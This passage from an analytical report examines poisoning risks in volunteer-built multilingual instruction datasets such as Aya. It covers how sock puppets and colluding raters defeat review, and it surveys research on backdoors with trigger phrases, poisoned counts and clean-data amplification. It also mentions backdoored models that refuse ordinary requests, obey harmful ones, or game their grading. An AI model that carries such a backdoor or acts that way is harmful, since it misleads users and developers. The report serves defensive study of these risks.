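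A well-made poisoned entry is even harder to catch, because it may contain nothing a reader can look up. In the earlier example of good recipes that end with a remark about the weather, a reader might become suspicious only at the third one. If 50 of 2,000 entries follow the pattern, a random sample of 100 has a 46% chance of including at least three. If only five do, the chance is about 0.1%. The reader must also remember the first odd ending when the third one comes up, perhaps days later, which is unlikely on platforms that show entries one at a time.

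So r depends at least as much on the fault as on the reader. Review by a few conscientious speakers can protect well against broken text and reasonably well against common factual errors, but it provides very little protection against a small set of fluent poisoned entries.

### When one person runs several accounts

Everything so far assumes honest reviewers. Aya let people sign in with a Discord or Google account and choose the languages they said they knew, and Singh and colleagues describe no test of fluency or check for duplicate accounts. One person could have secretly run several accounts, known as sock puppets, and used them to review their own work.

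A language with five active accounts might have a rule that three reviewers, drawn at random from the four accounts other than the author's, decide by majority. If the author controls two of the five accounts, only one sock puppet can review, and the honest reviewers can always outvote it. If the author controls three, the reviewers are drawn from two sock puppets and two honest people. Two of the four possible panels include both sock puppets, so the author wins the vote half the time. An author who controls four accounts always wins.

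A larger community is safer. If 15 accounts are active, which is Aya's median for the whole project, an author who controls three of them has a majority on only 3% of panels, and an author who controls five has a majority on 18%. But a panel can draw only on the accounts active at the time, which may be fewer than 15.

Whether an author needs a majority depends on how often honest reviewers notice the fault. For the same five accounts, the next table compares an obvious fault, which each honest reviewer recognises 95% of the time, with a subtle one, which each recognises 20% of the time. It assumes that honest reviewers judge independently and approve any entry in which they notice no fault.

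| Accounts the author controls | Obvious fault accepted | Subtle fault accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 90% |
| 2 | 7% | 94% |
| 3 | 55% | 98% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

Sock puppet accounts greatly help someone trying to get obviously bad entries past the review panel. They add little for someone submitting a subtly poisoned entry, because three honest reviewers would accept it nine times in ten. Rules against duplicate accounts are worth having, mainly because they keep out spam and crude abuse, but they do very little to stop subtle poisoning.

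Aya's organisers published originals whatever the reviewers thought, so an author did not need to win any vote. Sock puppets could still have raised an author's Aya Score, and they could mislead anyone estimating review coverage from the release. An original under one identifier and an edit under another would look like a reviewed entry even if one person made both.

Even honest reviewers may not be independent. Aya's contributors often learned the format together in group sessions, so people who misunderstood an instruction in the same way would approve one another's mistakes. Some volunteers contributed with their grandparents, which is a good way to collect a language, but a grandchild is not an ideal reviewer of a grandparent's entries. If a language has only four contributors and they all know each other, few entries might get an independent review, even if every entry has a second reader.

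### Research on colluding raters

Researchers who study paid crowd work have long known about the weakness of voting. *Social Turing Tests* (2012), a study that used crowds to identify fake social-network accounts, notes that majority voting is the most common way to get accurate answers from unreliable workers and that colluding workers can defeat it. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022), a survey, calls the use of many fake worker accounts a common type of fraud. Typically, one person gives the same careless answer from every account, and the platform then rejects the independent workers who disagree. Collusion between real people looks much the same in the data, but several people share the benefit.

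The survey also describes a defence that clusters workers to find the fake ones. It performed well in tests, but an attacker who can spot the gold items (questions whose correct answers the organisers already know) can answer those honestly and escape detection. A group that agrees on hundreds of odd answers stands out among thousands of workers, but in a small language with five reviewers and a few dozen judgements from each, two honest people with similar standards may look as suspicious as two sock puppets.

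The most detailed recent evidence comes from social media. Community Notes is a system on the platform X in which users write corrections to misleading posts and other users rate them as helpful or not. Its algorithm tries to separate a note's quality from the leanings of the people rating it, by modelling each rating as

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, iᵤ is how generous rater u is, and iₙ is how helpful note n is. The last term is large when the rater and the note lean the same way. The algorithm publishes a note if its estimated helpfulness is above 0.4 and its estimated lean is small. It also discards raters when fewer than two-thirds of their ratings match the final outcomes.

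Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran the real Community Notes algorithm on simulated ratings, so that they knew which notes were helpful. Each dataset had 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. In one experiment, some raters marked down every note that they thought good enough to publish. Once about 12% of raters consistently did this, the system published only unhelpful notes. These raters did not need to coordinate. The filter for unreliable raters removed most of them when they were below that level, but above it their votes changed the outcomes used to assess all raters, so the filter no longer identified them as unreliable.

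In a second experiment, the bad raters attacked only notes with a particular lean. When they made up about 20% of all raters, they suppressed every helpful note in the targeted group and left the rest unaffected. When Truong and colleagues varied how polarised the honest raters were and which notes they chose to rate, the share of bad raters needed to suppress 90% of the targeted notes ranged from 5% to 19%. The attack left a trace in the publication rate for targeted notes, which fell from around 20% to 1%.

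These percentages don't transfer directly to instruction data. The simulated raters were trying to bury good notes, whereas a poisoner wants bad entries accepted, and each note had an average of 92 ratings, far more than any entry in a small language will receive. But the reason the filter failed does apply. A system that scores reviewers by how well they agree with their peers works only while most of those peers are honest. In a language with five reviewer accounts, each account is 20% of the raters, and if one person runs three of them, the system would mark the two honest reviewers as unreliable.

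### Why averages hide small languages

A dataset can have high overall review coverage and still contain languages that nobody checked. Suppose independent reviewers read 90% of a project's 10,000 entries in one language and none of its 200 entries in another. Overall coverage is 88%. The organisers could truthfully report that number and still badly mislead a developer who wanted only the smaller language.

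Kreutzer and colleagues measured the same effect in the quality of web text by averaging their results in two ways. One average weights each language by its number of sentences, so large languages dominate, while the other counts every language equally.

| Collection | Correct, weighted by size | Correct, each language equal |
|---|---|---|
| mC4 | 92.66% | 72.40% |
| OSCAR | 98.72% | 87.21% |

More than 63% of the sentences in mC4 come from its eight largest languages, where the text is nearly perfect. Kreutzer and colleagues deliberately audited the smallest languages, so the right-hand column does not estimate quality across all the languages in each collection, but it does show how much bad text a high overall score can hide.

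Aya is much better balanced than a web crawl, with only 2% of its entries in English, but it covers 65 languages, so any one of them has little effect on the total. If all 79 Kurdish entries were wrong, the share of correct entries in the whole dataset would fall by 0.04 percentage points. A random check of 1,000 entries from the full dataset would include no Kurdish about two times in three. The approval ratio of 0.81 for volunteers' original entries also pools votes from every language, so it can hold little or no information about Zulu and Sindhi, where one person did all the writing and editing.

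## Recorded cases of faulty and hostile contributions

Published reports on volunteer-built data describe many more careless and mistaken entries than hostile ones. These reports are few, and most error figures for instruction datasets come from the datasets' own creators. Aya appears to have no published independent audit that gives a sample size and an error rate for each language.

### Format errors and wrong labels in Aya

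The largest error that Singh and colleagues describe, mentioned earlier, is a set of 3,684 submissions in English, Somali and Standard Arabic in which one contributor paired extracts of text with their continuations. These submissions are equivalent to about 1.8% of the published dataset. A model trained on such entries learns to continue a user's text instead of responding to it.

Recognizing the problem took no special skill, since anyone who read a few of these entries would have seen that they contained no request. But nothing on the platform stopped a contributor who kept making the same mistake. Singh and colleagues report finding "at least one" such contributor. They expect that other entries without instructions remain in the dataset, but they don't estimate how many.

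Entries filed under the wrong language are even harder to count, and nobody could relabel them on the platform. An English entry in the Somali data is easy to spot and remove later, but a Xhosa entry in the Zulu data would look right to most outsiders because the two languages are closely related. Zulu had only one active contributor who might have noticed the error.

### How often editors changed machine-translated prompts

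The figures for machine translation are firmer. Paid annotators reviewed 200 translated test prompts in each of six languages, with the English original beside each translation. They were told to keep edits small and to make them only if the translation changed the request, contained a grammatical mistake or followed the English too literally. They edited between 41% and 86.5% of the prompts, depending on the language, which Singh and colleagues call surprisingly high.

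Singh and colleagues also measured how much the annotators changed. They counted the word-level edits needed to turn each translation into its corrected version, then divided by the corrected version's word count. The last column shows that figure divided by the share of prompts edited, which gives a rough idea of how much work each faulty prompt needed.

| Language | Prompts edited | Words edited, all prompts | Words edited per faulty prompt (approx.) |
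|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 41.0% | 10.8% | 26% |
| Hindi | 60.0% | 6.2% | 10% |
| Serbian | 72.5% | 9.1% | 12% |
| Spanish | 75.5% | 9.1% | 12% |
| French | 84.5% | 5.6% | 7% |
| Russian | 86.5% | 37.4% | 43% |

French and Russian score equally badly in the first column, but a typical French correction changed one word in a fifteen-word prompt, while the Russian annotators rewrote more than two words in five. Arabic had the fewest edited prompts, but the edits were extensive. The translation model may have made fewer but more serious errors in Arabic, or the Arabic annotators may have ignored small errors. Only three or four people worked on each language, so one strict editor could account for much of the difference between two languages.

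Some of the edited prompts may have been usable, since reviewers could change a prompt just for stiff phrasing. Translated training data in smaller languages is still probably worse than these figures suggest, because all six languages are high-resource and reviewers had already removed prompts that depended on local knowledge, such as one about the name of American football. The same translation model produced the 19 translated datasets in the Aya Collection, and the project released nearly all of them without human correction.

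### Small checks on other instruction datasets

Keita and colleagues ran an automated checker on 50,000 machine-written drafts in Zarma. It flagged 4,563 (9.1%) as priorities for human attention, corrected another 2,535 (5.1%) and accepted the remaining 42,902 unchanged. Of the flagged drafts, 56.4% had problems with fluency, 24.1% misused suffixes and 19.5% had inconsistent tenses. The project recruited five volunteers for the human evaluation, all native speakers used to reading and writing Zarma.

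The 9.1% is the share of drafts the checker flagged, and the true error rate could be well above or below it. For example, if 5% of the accepted drafts were faulty, the checker would have missed 2,145 bad drafts, nearly half as many as it flagged. All three categories also cover only problems with language, so a fluent draft with a wrong date fits none of them.

*MURI* (2024) describes instruction data made in reverse, by taking an existing text as the completion and writing an instruction to fit it. Native speakers of 13 languages each judged 30 random pairs on five criteria. They rated the pairs fairly well overall, but in every language they found some completions with stray page headers, footers or metadata. Some instructions made sense only at a particular time, and others were ambiguous or too specific.

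Reading 30 pairs is enough to notice a common fault but not to measure how often it occurs. If a reader finds three bad pairs among the 30, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 27%. If they find none, it could still be around 10%. A project with one reader and a free afternoon can still learn a lot from 30 pairs, as long as it doesn't report the result as an error rate for the whole language.

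Sun, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Rapidly Developing High-quality Instruction Data and Evaluation Benchmark for Large Language Models*, compared models trained on translated Japanese data with models trained on data written directly in Japanese. Each dataset had about 52,000 entries. The first was a machine translation of Alpaca, an English dataset written by GPT-3.5. GPT-4 wrote the second, using 175 example tasks that had been translated into Japanese and corrected by two native speakers. GPT-4 also graded the trained models' answers to 80 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 5.30 with the translated data and 6.06 with the data written in Japanese. OpenCALM, which had already been trained on Japanese text, scored 3.36 and 4.75 respectively.

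These results are weak evidence that translation damages instruction data. The translated answers came from an older, less capable model, so they might have lost even with perfect translation. The judge was also the same model that generated the winning set.

### The "Quality at a Glance" audit

The audit by Kreutzer and colleagues, some of whose results appeared earlier, is much broader than any of these checks, but it examined web-crawled text, not volunteer instruction data. Two of its five collections, OSCAR and mC4, contain monolingual text. The other three, CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix, contain sentences automatically paired with supposed translations.

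Kreutzer and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers who between them were proficient in about 70 languages. The number of languages is high partly because someone who knows one Slavic or Turkic language can often judge several of its relatives. The volunteers labelled about 21,000 lines from 205 language portions, with one person judging each line. They used these categories:

- **Correct:** text in the right language and, for pairs, an acceptable translation. Volunteers separately marked correct lines that were only a word or short phrase, or were boilerplate such as a reference number.
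- **Wrong translation:** both sides are in the right languages but do not mean the same thing.
- **Wrong language:** at least one side is in some other language.
- **Not language:** at least one side is not language at all, such as a product code or a row of broken characters.

Volunteers also flagged offensive and pornographic lines. Kreutzer and colleagues asked them to be lenient about small mistakes, because the aim was to find an upper limit on quality. The table shows each collection's results and counts every audited language equally.

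| Collection | Correct | Wrong translation | Wrong language | Not language | Languages less than half correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 29.3% | 29.5% | 9.4% | 31.4% | 44 of 65 |
| ParaCrawl | 76.1% | 19.2% | 3.4% | 1.1% | 4 of 21 |
| WikiMatrix | 23.7% | 68.2% | 6.1% | 1.6% | 19 of 20 |
| OSCAR | 87.2% | n/a | 6.3% | 6.5% | 11 of 51 |
| mC4 | 72.4% | n/a | 16.0% | 11.4% | 9 of 48 |

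The worst errors often affected a whole language. Much of the text that mC4 labels as Shona, a language of Zimbabwe and Mozambique, is Kinyarwanda, and much of its Hawaiian is Twi, a language of Ghana. In 11 of the CCAligned languages, more than 10% of the sampled lines were pornographic. Kreutzer and colleagues also found that 48 of the 417 language codes in a sixth collection, JW300, stand for sign languages, but the text filed under them is in another language, mostly English or Spanish. This is probably because the source website had videos with sign-language interpretation on its pages.

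These faults went unreported because developers had mainly tested the collections by training models for large European languages, where the data was good. The consequences appeared in smaller languages. For 21 languages, Kreutzer and colleagues compared their results with the performance of a translation model trained on CCAligned, WikiMatrix and similar data. Translation quality correlated moderately with the share of correct lines (0.44), more strongly with the amount of data (0.66), and most strongly with the product of the two (0.73), which estimates how many good lines the model had to learn from.

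The error rates don't carry over to Aya, because a person wrote or edited every Aya entry and people rarely submit product codes. Either kind of data could have wrong language labels, and the developers of either could check quality only in languages they read. The audit's categories would need an addition before being used on instruction data, because a fluent false statement in the right language counts as correct.

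### Two analogies from Wikipedia

In two well-known cases, volunteers filled a language edition of Wikipedia with text that fluent speakers would not have accepted. Neither case involved instruction data, so they are only analogies, but both editions had open sign-up and very few readers.

In August 2020 a Reddit user pointed out that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written or edited tens of thousands of articles on Scots Wikipedia. Much of the text was English with some words swapped for Scots ones or respelled to look Scots. The teenager, who seems to have acted out of enthusiasm, had begun at age 12, about seven years earlier, and had become one of the site's administrators.

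Several things probably helped the articles last so long. Nearly all Scots speakers also read English, so they had little reason to consult the smaller encyclopedia. English speakers could follow the text well enough to find it plausible. Scots also has no single standard spelling, so a reader could mistake an odd form for someone else's dialect.

Kenneth Wehr, a German who had learned Greenlandic, took over Greenlandic Wikipedia around 2021 and found about 1,500 articles, almost all by people who did not speak the language. Many contained machine-translated text, and one gave Canada's population as 41. Faulty articles had stood for years because hardly any Greenlandic speakers used or edited the site. Wehr deleted most of the content, but new machine translations kept arriving and few speakers volunteered to write replacements. In 2025, he asked for the site to be closed.

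An instruction dataset has fewer casual readers than even a small Wikipedia. A Sindhi speaker is unlikely to come across a bad Aya entry through a search engine, as a Scots speaker could with the bad Scots Wikipedia articles. They may only see the entry's effect in a chatbot's answer, and they would have no way to trace it to its source.

### Careless work in a translation project

A good deal of poor work comes from people who want credit or money and care little about quality, which falls between an honest mistake and an attack. *Learnings from Technological Interventions in a Low Resource Language* (Mehta, Diddee and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually frank account of such work. The project collected translations from Hindi into Gondi, a language of central and southern India, so it too is only an analogy for instruction datasets.

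In four months of 2020, 164 people submitted 17,756 sentences through a phone app. Six of them, chiefly staff at a partner organisation, did most of the work. After the project removed gibberish, skipped sentences and Hindi text that contributors had copied or respelled without translating, 10,105 sentences (57%) were usable. Contributors had asked for an option to skip sentences they were unsure how to translate, but some used it to avoid long sentences.

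When interest in the app declined, the project began paying for each sentence that people translated over WhatsApp. Some contributors then rushed and translated badly. The most devoted contributors, who would spend more than ten minutes on a sentence and ask their neighbours for the right word, stopped contributing when they saw others earning more with inaccurate translations. Mehta and colleagues threw out nearly 12,000 sentences and returned to unpaid work. They recommend paying translators a fixed salary if a project pays them at all.

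Three Gondi speakers later scored samples of the data the project had kept. Translations from a ten-day workshop averaged 65.4, those from the app 58.6 and those from WhatsApp 36.5. Payment probably doesn't explain the WhatsApp score, because the project had already discarded the sentences it paid for. The scorers complained about words from other languages, and some of the low marks may reflect differences between Gondi dialects. Workshop participants translated in groups of four or five and argued over the wording, while app and WhatsApp contributors worked alone and unsupervised.

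The points that Aya and OpenAssistant awarded are a weaker temptation than money, but like money, they could drive away the careful contributors a small language needs most.

### Spam and abuse in OpenAssistant and Aya

OpenAssistant's organisers dealt with spam, trolling and pasted ChatGPT answers. In the sample described earlier, 4.6% of messages had been removed, but this share is a poor measure of hostility because it includes messages deleted for other reasons, and a single person could have written dozens of the removed messages.

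Of 270 contributors who answered a survey, 59% agreed that the messages they rated were of really high quality and 11% disagreed. But Kilcher and colleagues advertised the survey on the project's chat server, so keen contributors were more likely to answer.

Aya's organisers, by contrast, received no reports of hateful or toxic text in eight months. However, Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the Aya platform had no specific flag for toxic, harmful or offensive speech, whereas OpenAssistant's reviewers had labels for hate speech and sexual content. Aya reviewers could vote down or rewrite an insulting entry, but neither action would have counted as a report of abuse. They could also complain to an organiser or Language Ambassador, so the organisers would surely have heard about widespread abuse, but they might not have heard about a few dozen bad entries.

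Singh and colleagues point out that people also disagree about what is offensive. A contributor might write a partisan definition of a word such as "woke" that one reader finds fair and another finds insulting. If a language has only one active contributor, nobody except the person who wrote an entry judges whether it is offensive.

### Adversarial users of BlenderBot 3

Meta's public chatbot BlenderBot 3 provides some evidence of how people behave when almost anyone can take part. Meta put it on a website for adults in the United States in August 2022. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months and classed 60,128 of them (26%) as adversarial.

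The adversarial class includes a lot of mild behaviour. A conversation counted as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, so one flagged message was enough in any conversation shorter than 20 messages. Xu and colleagues call the split "relatively arbitrary". Paid raters who judged a sample found 23% of people's messages inappropriate in adversarial conversations, compared with 4.8% in the others.

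The users' ratings of the bot are more relevant to peer review. Users could give each of the bot's messages a thumbs up or thumbs down. Xu and colleagues asked paid raters to judge some of the messages that users had rated, along with some that they had not.

| Bot messages | Raters called them good, standard conversations | Raters called them good, adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Users gave a thumbs up | 91.7% | 80.9% |
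| Users gave no feedback | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Users marked them inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback was genuine even in adversarial conversations. The table supports this, but it also shows that a thumbs up adds little information. Raters approved of liked messages 7 percentage points more often than unrated ones in standard conversations, and 4 points more often in adversarial ones. Complaints were more informative, though raters still approved of about half the messages that users had marked as inappropriate.

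Xu and colleagues trained classifiers to tell good messages from bad. One trained on 94,428 reactions from the public was 80.7% accurate, while another trained on 22,928 judgements from paid raters was 88.8% accurate. Paid raters also labelled the test messages, which favours the second classifier. Even so, the result suggests that a small set of careful judgements can be more useful for training than a larger set of casual ones.

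Many people visit a chatbot to see what they can make it do, and they can be rude to it without consequence. Aya's volunteers signed up to write in their own languages, often alongside people they knew, so it would be wrong to infer that a quarter of them were hostile. Rudeness is also not a sign of poisoning.

### Whether anyone has found a planted backdoor

None of the cases above is a backdoor, and the published accounts of Aya and OpenAssistant do not describe a confirmed backdoor in their data. Singh and colleagues wrote in 2024 that data poisoning had "rarely been observed as a viable threat in practice", but also cited laboratory studies in which very few examples were enough to change a model.

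Finding no backdoor is reassuring only to the extent that someone would have noticed one. Suppose an organiser thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has planted a small set of poisoned entries in a language, and the project's checks find nothing. If the checks would expose such a set nine times in ten, the organiser's estimate should fall to about 1%. If they would expose it only one time in twenty, the estimate should fall only to about 9.5%. The second case is closer to the truth for small sets of fluent entries in a language with few readers.

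The recorded faults were also unusually easy to find. One Aya contributor made the same visible mistake thousands of times, the Zarma checker looked for bad grammar, and the web audit's volunteers looked for text in the wrong language. Hardly anyone was looking for fluent, correct entries that share an odd feature, so these cases provide very little evidence of how common such entries are.

To confirm a backdoor in the earlier example of recipes that mention an invented village, an investigator would have to train one model with the recipes and another without them, then check whether only the first adds the weather remark when a question names the village. A positive result would not prove intent, because an eccentric contributor might end every recipe with the weather. The investigator would need other evidence, such as several accounts that followed the same pattern and belonged to one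 person.

There are also reasons to think deliberate poisoning of these datasets really is rare. An attacker can't be sure that any developer will train on the entries or keep the completions, which the developers of Olmo 3 discarded. Models for small languages also have fewer users to influence, and someone who wants to spread a false claim in Somali can reach people sooner by posting it on social media. These arguments are weaker for a government or political group that cares about one particular language and can wait. They would also be weaker if an attacker had to write only a few entries, because an uncertain reward may justify a small amount of work.

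## How many poisoned examples it takes to change a model

In several published experiments, a few dozen to a few hundred poisoned entries changed the behaviour of a fine-tuned model, and just ten were enough for some models. One person could easily write that many, since one well-meaning Aya contributor submitted thousands of malformed entries. But the number needed varies a lot with the model, the training settings and the test, all of which the researchers chose.

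### The 2023 experiments

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who can slip 50 to 500 entries into a much larger instruction dataset. The attacker wants the model to treat any text that mentions a chosen phrase as positive, even if the text is an insult. Wan and colleagues fine-tuned versions of T5, an open model from Google, on ten datasets about sentiment and toxic language. They used about 500 entries from each dataset and poisoned five of the ten.

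They then tested the models on thirteen other classification datasets not used in training. Every test text was negative and contained the phrase. With 100 poisoned entries, about 2% of the training data, the 3-billion-parameter model classified 92.8% of these texts as positive.

Those 100 entries had wrong labels, such as hostile text marked as positive. When Wan and colleagues used only correctly labelled entries, the success rate was 55.6% with 100 entries, 71.6% with 200 and 77.6% with 400, still lower than with 100 mislabelled entries.

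A second set of experiments aimed to ruin the model's answers on any task when the phrase appeared. With five poisoned entries in each affected training task, scores on 119 unseen tasks fell by 38.8 points on average. An unpoisoned model lost about 8 points on the same test, because inserting the phrase made some reference answers wrong.

In *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) changed only the instructions in the training data, leaving the texts and labels intact. They altered as few as 1% of the training entries, then measured how often the altered instruction made a model give the attacker's chosen answer. On four classification datasets, their most effective method succeeded 95.4% of the time on average, while the best method that altered the texts averaged 46.0%. The best result on one of the four, a set of tweets labelled by emotion, was 88.5%, although the abstract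 reports success above 90% on all of them. The effect also carried over to 15 datasets that contained no poison.

Both studies relied heavily on classification, where the model picks from a short list of answers. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) covers open-ended requests, which are closer to what volunteers write. The training set had 52,000 English instructions with answers by GPT-4, and the researchers poisoned 520 to 5,200 of these pairs (1% to 10%). Some of the poisoned answers mentioned a particular brand. Others politely refused an ordinary request and gave a plausible reason.

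Models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters picked up both habits. As the share of poisoned examples rose, the models mentioned the brand more often, especially the larger ones. Llama 2, a newer model about the size of the largest of these, was more resistant when the share was 5% or less. The smallest number of poisoned examples tested was 520, so these results don't show what effect 50 would have.

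### Why a reviewer might approve these entries

Correctly labelled poison, like the recipes that end with the weather, can be detected only from a pattern across many entries. Checked on its own, a film review labelled positive passes if it really is positive, and an altered instruction passes if it still makes sense for the task.

Fluency doesn't help identify the poisoned answers either. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* reports their perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text and is lower for fluent text. The original answers averaged 3.90, the answers with the brand 4.86 and the refusals 3.68, so the refusals were slightly more fluent than the answers they replaced.

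A language model gave these scores, though, and a person might do better. An Aya reviewer would probably vote down a polite refusal to explain how aeroplanes fly, because the guidelines asked for a full answer. A brand name in an otherwise useful list of ideas for a dinner party would get through more easily, at least the first few times.

Ordinary review can still make an attack harder. If reviewers reject every wrong label, the attacker has to use correct ones, which reduced the attack's success rate with 100 poisoned entries from 92.8% to 55.6% in the first experiment by Wan and colleagues. This only works if rejected entries are kept out of the dataset, which was not the case in Aya.

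### From percentages to counts

Researchers used to describe the amount of poison mainly as a percentage of the training data. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) cites an attack in which poisoning 0.1% of the data raised the share of negative responses from 0% to 40%. An organiser can't tell from a percentage alone how much work the attacker had to do, since 0.1% is five entries in a dataset of 5,000 but 513,000 in the 513-million-entry Aya Collection. Percentages also make it seem that a project can protect itself by growing, because each bad entry becomes a smaller part of the whole.

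In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses ordinary text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models generally received more text, with the largest receiving over 20 times as much as the smallest. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

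The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. Souly and colleagues measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably damaged text, and with 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so judging the risk by percentage would have made the largest model seem about 20 times safer than the smallest.

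Souly and colleagues ran separate experiments on fine-tuning, the stage that uses instruction data. In one, they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer English questions in German when a trigger appeared. The attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned entries, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 entries. Ninety entries are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. They found the same pattern when they taught Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

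They summarised the GPT-3.5 results with a fitted formula:

S = (2/n)^(0.9ᵇ)

Here S is the attack success rate as a fraction, n is the size of the dataset and b is the number of poisoned entries. As b grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1. Under this formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 entries raises the number of poisoned entries needed for 80% success by only about 17%, from 32 to 37. Both counts are too low, probably because the published coefficients are rounded. The formula also applies only to the range of sizes tested, and each result in that range comes from one to three runs.

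Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) used even fewer poisoned entries in *PoisonForge*. They added ten to 1,000 clean entries and fine-tuned 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The attack aimed to make a model insert chosen content, such as a particular year, whenever it did one kind of task, such as writing a poem from a title. It used no separate trigger. They tried 16 versions of the attack on each model, and for 11 of the 12 models the best version succeeded more than 70% of the time.

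The average success rate across all versions and models was 38.8%, which is a better guide to what an attacker could expect if they couldn't test each version on the developer's model. Success fell as the answers got longer, from 34% for answers of 100 words to 12% for 1,000 words. But the attack was hard to notice from outside, because the chosen content appeared in only 0.47% of answers to other tasks and scores on standard benchmarks changed by about one percentage point.

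### What these counts mean for a dataset like Aya

Adding 250 poisoned entries to Aya would increase its 204,114 entries by about 0.12%. If all 250 were in Kurdish, its smallest language with 79 entries, they would more than quadruple that language's data, whereas in Malagasy, the largest, they would add 1.7%. Counting new entries by language is therefore an easy way to notice a flood of submissions to a very small language, but it would help little with a large one.

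The figure of 250 comes from pretraining, however, so it is not a threshold for Aya. A poisoned document in that experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, while the ten poisoned entries in PoisonForge totaled about 3,000 tokens. At those lengths, 250 documents contain as many tokens as roughly 1,400 entries. Tokens may not be the right unit either, since some developers, including Üstün and colleagues, weight every entry equally in training.

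The two stages differ in other ways too. Pretraining builds a model from scratch and usually shows it each document once, whereas fine-tuning starts with a model that already writes well, and developers often repeat the data. The behaviour an attacker wants to teach also matters. Half a page of gibberish might teach a model quickly, but any reader of the language would reject it.

The fine-tuning results are more relevant to instruction datasets, and they suggest that fewer poisoned examples are enough to change a model. In the earlier sampling example, a reviewer who read 100 of a language's 2,000 entries had only a 12% chance of catching any of 50 very subtle poisoned entries.

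### When clean data strengthens the poison

The results so far suggest that adding clean data does little to weaken an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) even found cases in which an attack works only when clean data is added.

Their main experiment relied on subliminal learning, an effect in which one model picks up another's behavior from unrelated data if both started out as the same model. They used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They told one copy to answer only in German and asked it to continue lists of numbers. Every request contained the same first name, which was the trigger. They kept 5,000 replies that consisted only of numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them, without the instruction about German.

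Clarke and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model ordinary requests that included the trigger name, such as one for a short story, and it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 clean number lists to the fine-tuning data, which the original model had written for requests with other names or no name. A model fine-tuned on this mixture answered in German 72.0% of the time when the trigger name appeared, and never when it didn't.

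The extra training that came with the bigger dataset does not explain the result. Training on the 5,000 poisoned entries alone for the same number of steps still gave 0%. Training on 100,000 poisoned entries alone gave at most 4.0%.

Clarke and colleagues saw the same effect in experiments that did not involve subliminal learning:

- **Bird names:** They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 entries that paired the trigger with obsolete names for birds. When the trigger appeared in general questions, the model answered like someone from the 19th century 8.1% of the time. After they added 20,000 entries with current bird names and no trigger, it did so 71.9% of the time.
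- **Cheating on tasks:** They used entries in which an assistant games the way its work is graded, together with an instruction that encourages this. Trained only on these entries, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to other questions 6.7% of the time under that instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. In a mixture with 80% clean entries, the rate was 15.7%.
- **Handwritten digits:** They trained a small image classifier on 500 digits that had a white patch and the wrong label. It then misread 9.8% of patched digits of other kinds. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits of the same kinds as the poisoned ones, without the patch, raised this to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 digits of other kinds instead lowered it to 6.2%.

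The digits show that the clean data has to provide the right contrast. More data of any kind is not enough.

### The regression account

Clarke and colleagues offer a statistical explanation. In the poisoned number lists, the task and the trigger, a single name, always occur together, so either could be what goes with German. Training tends to make the smallest change that fits the data. Because the task makes up much more of each entry than the name does, that change is to link German with number lists. Nobody notices this link in ordinary conversation, which contains no number lists. The clean lists rule it out because they contain the same task without any German influence, so the model links German with the name instead.

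The earlier example of poisoned recipes works in a similar way. If every cooking question in a dataset mentions the invented village and every answer ends with the weather, a model may learn to end all recipes with the weather. Honest contributors who add ordinary recipes teach it to do so only when the question mentions the village.

Clarke and colleagues express the idea as a regression with a penalty for large changes, which gives the formula

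L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qm))

L is the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, p is the number of poisoned entries, and m is the number of clean ones. The similarity between the clean and poisoned tasks, q, ranges from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The constant a describes how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task, and c, which is much larger, describes how hard it is to link the behaviour to the trigger. The table uses a = 50 and c = 1,500, which Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration.

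| Poisoned entries (p) | Clean entries (m) | Similarity (q) | Backdoor strength (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | n/a | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.03 |

The formula reproduces the main pattern: clean data helps the attack only if it resembles the poison, and no amount of it makes up for having too few poisoned entries. The constants are illustrative, so the match between 0.76 and the measured 72.0% is not evidence for the formula. The minimum was also much sharper in the real experiments. With 100,000 clean entries, 400 poisoned ones had no effect, although the formula gives 0.21, while 500 gave 18.0% and 1,500 gave 70.0%. The formula also can't explain why a second model, Gemma 3, learned from 50,000 or more poisoned entries without any clean data.

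### Conditions and limits of the effect

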